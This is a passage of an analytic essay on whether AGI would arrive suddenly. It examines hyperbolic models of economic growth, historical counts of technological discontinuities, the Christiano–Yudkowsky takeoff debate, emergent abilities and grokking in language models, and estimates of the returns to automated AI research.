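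Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses an example to show why technology matters so much. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, it adds as many units of every input as it produced in output, so the first generation takes each input from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation adds four units of each input, which takes them from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later it is 42 × 42, or 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled each generation.

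The example also shows why the infinity isn't literal. It advances one generation at a time, so its numbers become enormous but never infinite. Real inventions also take time to spread, and Roodman points out that such delays rule out an infinite result.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts like Davidson's follow trivially from their assumptions. If capital is the only input and a fixed share of output is reinvested in it, the amount of capital added each year is proportional to the existing stock raised to some power. If that power is slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, but if it is slightly above 1, capital becomes infinite at a finite date. The assumed power does determine the result, as the paper objects, but at today's growth rates, economies with powers of 0.99 and 1.01 would look much the same for centuries. The more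 important question is whether the power is well above 1. That depends on how much progress extra research effort produces in AI, which can't be inferred from ancient population figures.

### Milestones from the galaxy to the internet

Writers on "Big History", who treat the universe, life and human society as one continuous story, have fitted curves to lists of important events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this popular in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. One of his charts used 27 milestones compiled by the physicist Modis, from the first stars of the Milky Way through sexual reproduction, stone tools and farming to the internet. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential and expected the singularity in about 2045. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a list of 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

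Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps between milestones into rates by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. Both lists then fitted hyperbolas almost perfectly:

$$y=\frac{2.054}{2029-t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=\frac{1.886}{(2027-t)^{1.01}}$$

Here y is the number of milestones per year, and the left-hand formula is for Modis's list and the right-hand one for Panov's. Milestones came roughly once a century 200 years before the end date, once a millennium 2,000 years before it, and once every billion years two billion years before it. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men had chosen and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because the two lists shared no sources, yet gave nearly the same curve and nearly the same date as von Foerster's formula.

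The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people divide the recent past more finely than the distant past, and that habit can produce this curve whatever happened in history. Suppose a compiler chooses events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, each half as far from the present as the last. The gap after each event is then half its distance from the present, so the rate of events is 2 divided by that distance. This is nearly Korotayev's formula, and it reaches infinity in the compiler's own lifetime. A compiler with the same habit in 1500 would have found a singularity near 1500. Two compilers can share this habit even if they use different books.

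The excellent fit does not make the date reliable, because the date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving the end date from 2029 to 2129 changes the rate that the formula gives for two million years ago by only 0.005%. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, while Korotayev's gave 2027. Sergey Grinchenko had found 1981 from a similar series.

The formula for Modis's list also makes a prediction that people can check now. Adding up its rate from 2000 to the end of 2026 gives

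$$2.054\times\ln\frac{29}{2}\approx5.5$$

so the world should have passed five or six milestones comparable to the Industrial Revolution in that time. Someone determined to find them could count smartphones, gene editing and a few others, but by that standard the nineteenth century had dozens.

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. He argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. When an S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher, so the two are hard to tell apart in early data. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as the latest milestone, about as important as the internet, and expects the next one around 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) fits milestones from fire to AI with a curve whose rate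 of change is now near its peak and may soon begin to fall. Similar lists of milestones have therefore been used to support both a singularity and a slowdown.

Modis is right that real growth runs into limits, but his method is no better at locating them. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population. Ten years later, about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

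Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion either. He interprets the date as roughly the point where a long acceleration gives way to a slowdown, as happened with population in the 1970s. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't come from the formula. Every hyperbolic trend has to fail before its end date, and we can't tell from the mathematics what will replace it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, proposed a different growth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time and then switches to a much faster one. The figures below come from his preferred version of the model. The first row describes the growth of animal brains, which he included as a reference point.

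| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold |

World output doubles about every 15 years, more slowly than the 6.3 years Hanson's model gives for industrial growth. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the switch to industry is slow and still under way. His model fitted two million years of estimated output with an average error of 1.7%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

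To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed growth up by about as much as the earlier ones had. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He remarked on how precise this seems, but the range is based on only three ratios, one of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of economies. In another version of his model, which fitted almost as well, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), written in June 1998, a few months before the paper, had given a range of one month to four years. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a 60- to 250-fold speed-up from a doubling time of 15 years and gave the result as a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

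His dates for the switch are even less precise. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry did. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so by that comparison the next mode was overdue. Brains doubled in size 16 times, and if the industrial economy doubles as many times, the switch would come around 2075.

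The model has had mixed success in predicting data that was not used to fit it. Using figures only up to 1900, the version that Hanson liked less would have predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version would have predicted 22-fold growth. It also implies that world output should be growing by 5% or 6% a year in the 2020s, but the actual rate is about 3%.

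Hanson has a better argument that AI might start a new growth mode, one that doesn't depend on the curve. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an innovation that replaced human labour would affect nearly everything, while even a huge advance in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the economy. He pictures tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. If many jobs need about the same level of ability, they form a plateau, and a small further rise floods them all at once. He expects a wide plateau mainly if the machines are copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most things. Today's AI is far more uneven, and has become able to do some tasks years before others.

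### Roodman's random histories

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the hyperbolic model. In his version, the growth rate of world output depends on the size of that output, a constant, and random shocks such as plagues and wars. He fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BC, when about four million people lived on roughly $400 a year each, to 2019. His best estimate of k was 0.55, give or take 0.05. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output only a possibility, but the model put the chance of no explosion at about 10⁻⁶⁹. The median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

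That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman says it doesn't account for uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the structure is wrong can ignore the probability's 69 zeros, because that 10% is a much larger source of doubt.

The date of the explosion also varies widely by chance across the model's simulated histories. Of twenty runs that started in 10,000 BC, one exploded before 3000 BC, and others had not exploded by AD 5000. The range around 2047 is narrow because the forecast uses the size of the economy in 2019.

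Roodman then tested whether the Industrial Revolution was just noise around a smooth trend. He fitted the model to data up to 1700, used it to predict output in 1820, and repeated this for later dates. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 ranked almost as high, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. Output has been lower than predicted at each date tested since 1990. A smooth hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 would need growth of more than 8% a year by now.

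He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He still thinks another economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, and that AI is the most plausible cause.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

All these fits need figures for periods when almost nobody recorded them. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces the numbers behind a classic 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer found that population growth had risen in proportion to population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The most reliable of the newer archaeological data he examined conflicted, at least weakly, with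 Kremer's pattern. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well.

An error in one population figure can remove the acceleration. The usual estimates are close to 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed down.

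Christiano accepted much of this in his reply, but argued that data too poor to support a smooth acceleration are also too poor to support separate growth modes. He preferred the smooth version by default because it needs fewer adjustable parameters and because growth kept accelerating for centuries after 1500, when the records are better.

Roodman complained instead, in his own reply to Garfinkel, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size (k = 1), although any k above zero gives infinity at a finite date. Roodman was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes. He added that Hanson's reasoning, if carried further, also leads to a singularity, since a growth mode that doubles output in days might give way within days to one that doubles it in seconds.

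### Why a smooth curve is no evidence for a jump

A hyperbolic growth curve is continuous up to the point where it goes to infinity, so someone who accepts the fit should expect AI progress to stay on a trend that anyone can plot. That infinity, like the one in the equations for the Big Bang, marks where the formula fails and does not predict a sudden event. If the hyperbolic account of history is right, it supports fast but continuous acceleration and is evidence against the claim that nobody could see AGI coming.

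The point where the curve seems to shoot up depends on the scale of the chart, as with the timelines of past revolutions, because the curve has no actual bend where fast growth begins.

The curves are also fitted to population, economic output and lists of milestones, which contain no information about whether AI will become general in one step or whether one developer will build it well ahead of the rest. These forecasts include AI only as a guess about what could keep the growth going.

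Hanson's modes fit the single-event claim better because they include breaks in the trend. But in his account, a new mode starts as a small part of the economy and grows at its own fast rate long before it affects the total. In Christiano's AI example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about five percentage points to world growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. Statisticians could measure such a sector years earlier, when it was still a hundredth of the economy.

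## Counting past jumps in technology and in AI

To find out how often technologies leap ahead of their own past trends, researchers have to plot the progress of many technologies and count the jumps. A curve fitted to all of history can't show how often they occur. The count gives a base rate for technology in general, which doesn't account for anything that might be special about AI.

### Thirty-eight trends

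The research group AI Impacts (2015) has made the most thorough count, last updated in 2021, which covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, depending on its shape so far, and calculated how many years early the record came. They counted a record that came at least ten years early as a discontinuity, and one that came at least a hundred years early as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

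*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced large, robust jumps. One event can affect several trends, so these ten caused 14 jumps in 12 of the 38 trends.

Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. A rough check that assumes steady doubling gives a similar figure. Explosive power had doubled twice in a thousand years, and going from two to 4,500 takes another 11 doublings, or about 5,500 years at the old rate. If progress had followed a straight line instead, the same jump would come to three million years. The estimated size of a jump therefore depends heavily on the assumed trend, even when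 nobody doubts that there was a jump.

The result also depends on what people measure. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make a blast of a given size cheaper to produce, so a chart of cost might show no jump.

Another example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 degrees a year. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity at much more than 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, 140 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

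Progress is often faster after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a jump in AI, we should therefore expect progress to continue faster than before.

One of the ten events is a much smaller jump if the earlier trend was hyperbolic. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend that fitted the ship data better. Anyone who thinks AI progress is hyperbolic has to measure jumps against that steeper trend, and will find fewer of them.

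### From a count to a rate

Each trend had an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or roughly a 1% chance of such a jump per decade.

This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers mostly chose trends they suspected had jumps, and offered rewards to people who suggested more. AI Impacts therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

Other features of the data make the rate too low for a modern technology. Some of the records cover thousands of years in which little changed, and most of the jumps came after 1800. If all 14 had happened since then, and each record covered a century of that period on average, the rate would be 14 jumps in 380 trend-decades, or 3.7% per decade. A hundred years is also a very demanding standard for AI, because the field is only about 70 years old. Lowering it to ten years raises the number of robust jumps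 from 14 to 20, and the rate from 1% to about 1.4%. Including the doubtful cases gives 88 jumps and a rate of about 6%.

A rate of jumps per decade indicates how likely a trend is to jump soon. The single-event claim is that AI will reach a particular level by jumping over the stretch that leads to it, so the share of all progress that came in jumps is more useful for assessing it. In an average trend, 14% of total progress came in large, robust jumps. If AGI is simply some point on a scale of ability, the chance that AI will reach it in such a jump is therefore about 14%, which is also an overestimate because of how the trends were selected.

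The 16 product features in the study, such as the size of ships, had an average of two large jumps each, while the six measures of how well a product did its main job had none. General ability is much closer to AI's main job than to a side feature, so this is a reason to estimate less than 14%, although six trends are very few.

The study's two AI trends were also smooth. The best chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, and Grace found their progress so steady that a point four years ahead stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

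A forecaster who follows many AI abilities has a substantial chance of seeing a large jump in at least one, even if a jump in any particular ability is unlikely. If fifty abilities each have an independent 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A jump in one ability is therefore little evidence that AI as a whole advances in jumps.

Some jumps happen when steady progress on one measure passes a threshold and causes a sudden change in another. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of the time, but it could not cross an ocean. For 16 years, aeroplanes improved in speed and range without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. The first aeroplane to fly across non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as any liner. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range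 of aeroplanes, rather than only Atlantic crossings, could have predicted the jump.

The study does not cover the nuclear comparison that people most often apply to AI. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that this comparison is about a single pile of uranium going from nearly inert to extremely reactive, as in Fermi's experiment, and not about the power of bombs. Whether AI research has a similar threshold depends on how its feedback works, and counting inventions can't settle that.

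### Whether a worse version comes first

In his 2018 post on takeoff, Christiano argued that jumps should be rare. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody can probably build one that is slightly worse. That weaker AI would still be very useful, so companies have a strong incentive to build and sell it as soon as they can. By the time the powerful version arrives, the weaker one will already have changed the world a great deal. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate.

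Yudkowsky replied in 2021, accepting that every invention has precursors but denying that their effects are proportional to how close they are to the final version. He thought ideas and computing power could accumulate smoothly and still produce abrupt results. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of its speed. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and had 10% of its transactions. AlphaGo relied mostly on existing techniques, yet he thinks it clearly broke the trend in Go.

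Christiano answered that these cases came from fields where few people were trying. Individual programmers had written some of the strongest earlier Go programs, and then a large, well-funded laboratory took up the problem. He thought even this produced a jump of only a few years. The first aeroplanes were nearly useless, and by the time aeroplanes mattered, an industry was improving them. He expected companies to invest so much in AI before AGI that no large, easy improvement would be left to find.

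The AI Impacts study gives each of them some support. Products' main functions improved smoothly, which fits Christiano's argument that people don't leave valuable improvements unmade. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and still produced an enormous jump. Heavy spending makes it unlikely that people have missed an easy improvement of a familiar kind, but it doesn't rule out an unfamiliar mechanism and may lead people to find one.

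They also disagreed about which trends matter. On a standard test of how well a program predicts text, the language model GPT-3 mostly continued an existing trend. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the trend didn't show what score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game because they point to a smooth line and then promise that quite different things will be smooth too. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict revenue, jobs or any benchmark instead, and that critics who thought those were the wrong measures could propose others.

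### What each of them predicted

Both men expected fairly steady progress for some years, so they had trouble finding anything to bet on. They settled on whether an AI would by 2025 reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

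Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard under the contestants' rules. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who stressed that the method was not specific to the task. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had. If the bet was a fair test of their views, someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's.

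The bet was only a partial test. Christiano had said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said that the bet had little to do with whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated proofs and there was hardly a trend to extend. The gold medal also followed a slightly worse result. In July 2024, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems and needed people to translate the questions into a formal language.

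Christiano's forecast of AI investment was more accurate. In 2021 he expected spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, before AGI. Yudkowsky said that a world with trillions in AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. Christiano also expected programming assistants to start out poor and get steadily better, and they did.

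Christiano was less successful with the details. He guessed that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would start below $10 million and double every year. Four doublings would bring it to less than $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its programming tool had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within six months of general release. Christiano was also badly wrong in expecting NVIDIA to fall behind other companies that benefit from AI.

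None of this is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for years of ordinary progress before the decisive step. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without any dramatic AGI, Yudkowsky said only mildly. Because his view allows almost anything before the final event, whether progress is steady or fast until then is weak evidence either way.

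### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Language models soon provided a test case for the argument about smooth inputs and abrupt outputs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

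Arithmetic is the best-known example. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time. The version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. OpenAI had not tested any size in between, so some of the apparent suddenness comes from the gap between the two sizes.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rules had created many of these jumps. The usual rule for arithmetic gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the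 right option first. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough rule.

A task with ten steps shows how this works. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then

$$P=p^{10}$$

Now suppose that the model's success on each step rises by exactly ten percentage points a year.

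| Year | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 89% | 31% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the model would probably score zero in the first year and one or less in the second. Over the first five years, its whole-task score rises by an average of 7.8 points a year. Extending that line gives a prediction of 39% for the sixth year. The actual score is 51 points higher, which looks like a jump of more than six years of progress at the earlier rate, even though nothing unusual happened to the model.

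This explains the jump, but the jump is still real, because the year-three model is almost useless to anyone who needs the whole task done. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that people could have anticipated the jump with a better measure, but not that the ability people wanted had arrived gradually.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that all tasks will become possible at once. To have an even chance of finishing a ten-step task, a model has to get each step right 93.3% of the time. For a hundred steps it needs 99.3%, and for a thousand it needs 99.93%. If the model's error rate halves every year, each tenfold increase in length takes a little over three more years. Steady progress would then produce many small "events", one for each length of task, spread over a decade or more. They would come closer together only if errors fell faster, or if the model learned to correct its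 own mistakes, since the arithmetic assumes that one error ruins the whole task.

Later work suggests that scoring rules are only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value, and then began to rise. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit. The threshold therefore came from the models rather than the scoring rules, though someone who knew its value could have predicted the improvement.

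In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found another source of apparent jumps. They trained many copies of the same small model, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. On some tasks, the copies split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The chance of learning the task rose gradually with model size, but a laboratory that trained only one copy of each size would see a sudden change from failure to success.

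*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models, and also covers models trained to reason. It found its papers by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which is a sensible way to review a debate. But like the choice of trends in the AI Impacts study, this method can't show how common jumps are among all the abilities models acquire.

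### Sudden generalisation during training

Jumps can also happen while developers are training a single model. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described one such jump, which they called "grokking". They trained a small network on half of all the possible problems in a kind of arithmetic where numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network answered those problems almost perfectly, but it did badly on the other half because it had only memorised answers. The researchers kept training it, and after nearly a million steps it solved the unseen problems almost perfectly too.

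Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network in 2023 to find out what had happened. Their network had learned to add by turning each number into a rotation around a circle and combining the rotations. It memorised the training problems in about the first 1,400 passes through the data. The rotation method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the score on unseen problems stayed poor. Over the next few thousand passes, the network lost its memorised answers and the score rose sharply. The training process penalised large parameter values, which favoured a compact general method over a long list of answers.

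Grokking is the best small-scale example of the kind of jump that believers in a single event expect, because a network goes from narrow memorisation to a general method with no warning on the usual test. But the general method grew gradually, and a better measurement could have revealed it. Nanda's team could design that measurement only after working out how the finished network did its arithmetic, and nobody understands general intelligence well enough to do the same for AGI.

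The example shouldn't carry too much weight. The networks were tiny and were trained on the same few thousand problems repeatedly, while large language models are trained on most of their text only a few times. Each network also suddenly learned just one arithmetic operation, which is very far from most intellectual work.

### From one task to many

AI has already become much more general, so people can look for a jump in its history. A good way to track the change is to ask what developers or users had to do to get a system to perform a new task.

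| Year | System | What it could do | What a new task required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | New labelled examples and more training |
| 2015 | DeepMind's Atari player | Learn 49 video games with one method | A separately trained network for each game |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | Apply what it had learned from general text to many language tasks | A short extra round of training |
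| 2019 | GPT-2 | Attempt tasks without extra training, often badly | A suitably worded prompt |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Do many of those tasks usefully | A few examples in the prompt |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | Follow instructions in conversation | A request in ordinary words |
| 2024 | o1 | Reason at length before answering | A request in ordinary words |

One candidate for the decisive event is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 points, about two more than the best earlier systems. That was a good result, but not a leap towards general intelligence. The design's main advantage was that it could process all the words of a training text in parallel, which let developers train much larger models. The transformer was a change of mechanism,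 but its effects came slowly, with GPT-3 appearing three years later and ChatGPT more than five years later.

GPT-3 is a better candidate for a jump, because it was the first model that many people could put to work on a new task just by describing it. But GPT-2 had shown the same behaviour 15 months earlier, in a much weaker form. In OpenAI's tests, its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random. On a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-2 got 4% right and GPT-3 got 30%, still well below the best specialised system of the time, which got about 44%.

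Forecasters could have predicted part of that improvement. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. GPT-3's error was close to what the formula predicted. The formula did not show which tasks the model could do, so Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth lines is fair here. GPT-3's specific abilities surprised people much more than the amount of overall progress.

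ChatGPT had the most sudden effect on the public. By one widely reported estimate, it had 100 million users within about two months. Developers had already had access to similar models for months, and OpenAI's main changes were to train it for conversation and offer it free on a simple website. Its effect on the public was therefore more abrupt than the gain in ability.

The clearest jump in ability came from training models to reason. OpenAI trained o1, announced in September 2024, on problems whose answers a computer could check, and the model learned to work through long chains of steps. On a difficult American mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. If scores had previously been rising by five points a year, that gain would equal more than a decade of progress.

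That jump was confined to certain kinds of work. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics and programming, but not for some writing tasks. The basic idea was also already in use, since researchers had known since early 2022 that models did better when a prompt asked them to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's lead lasted only until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched o1 on the same exam, and published its method. During the training of an experimental version, the score climbed from 16% to 71% over thousands of steps, so the developers could watch a gradual improvement that seemed to outsiders to come all at once.

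None of these steps meets the full single-event claim. Seven years separate the transformer from o1, and several companies contributed along the way.

The record of past jumps doesn't rule out a single event that has yet to happen, but it makes the idea less natural than it was in 2012, when no system had any noticeable generality and it was easy to imagine generality arriving all at once. The case for a single event now has to depend on a different kind of step from those in the record, such as AI taking over AI research.

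## Working out whether AI research could speed itself up

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. It is now the mechanism people most often propose for a sudden transition. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two economists point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for research that no longer needs people. In the loosest sense, it is already happening. It is harder to tell whether the feedback could keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

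Progress speeds up only if AI's capacity for research grows faster than discoveries get harder to make. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones take more work. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

### The returns parameter r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this race as a single number, r. They imagine AI that can do all the research on AI software, running on a fixed stock of chips. Software here includes training methods, data and the tools around a model, and it "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much research. r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort ever put into the field doubles.

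One doubling of software therefore takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies that effort by 2 to the power 1/r. Each doubling also needs that many times as much work as the doubling before it. But once AI does the research, every doubling of software doubles the research workforce as well, which halves the time the work takes. If T is the length of a doubling, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

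Suppose software doubles in six months, which Eth and Davidson estimate is about the current rate. If r is 1.5, the next doubling needs 1.59 times as much work, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 4.8 months. The next two take 3.8 and 3.0 months, and the infinite series of doublings fits into about 29 months, as in hyperbolic growth. If r is 0.8, progress slows down, and the doublings after the first take 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months.

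| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Whole series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | Never |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 4.1 years | After 11.3 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.2 years | After 29 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 1.3 years | After 16 months |

Whether r is above 1 matters less than people often suggest. Over the first few years, an r of 1.07 would have almost the same effect as an r of 1, and nobody would notice when r passed 1. An r of 1.5 or 3 would have a very different effect.

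The end dates aren't literal, because r must fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Eth and Davidson think this limit may be far away. By common estimates, a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up. The largest AI training runs already used close to 10²⁶ when they wrote. If the estimates for the brain are roughly right, matching its learning efficiency would therefore be at least a hundredfold improvement, or nearly seven doublings.

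Automation would also bring a one-off gain in speed, whatever the value of r. The chips that train a leading model can then run a huge number of copies of it. Eth and Davidson guess that this extra labour might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. Starting from one month, even an r of 0.7, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself, gives progressively longer doublings of 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in ten months, which they think is roughly comparable to a recent year's progress from software and hardware together.

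### Why nobody knows whether r is above 1

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees, used as a measure of research effort, grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, though they put little weight on that figure. The research group Epoch AI analyzed image recognition more carefully and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem.

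Those figures mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power and the AI in their scenario would not. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60% if the stock of chips stays fixed and people don't intervene. Their adjustments to the measured figures are judgements, and they are large enough to decide the answer.

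Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also got estimates both above and below 1 and warned that the available measures of research input and output are very poor. More detailed models have the same problem. A reader of Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, complained that half the inputs to one of its central estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The reader worried that people would mistake formal presentation for evidence, which is a fair worry about this whole literature.

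Using a single r also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. He therefore splits r into a measure of efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do) and a measure of capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all).

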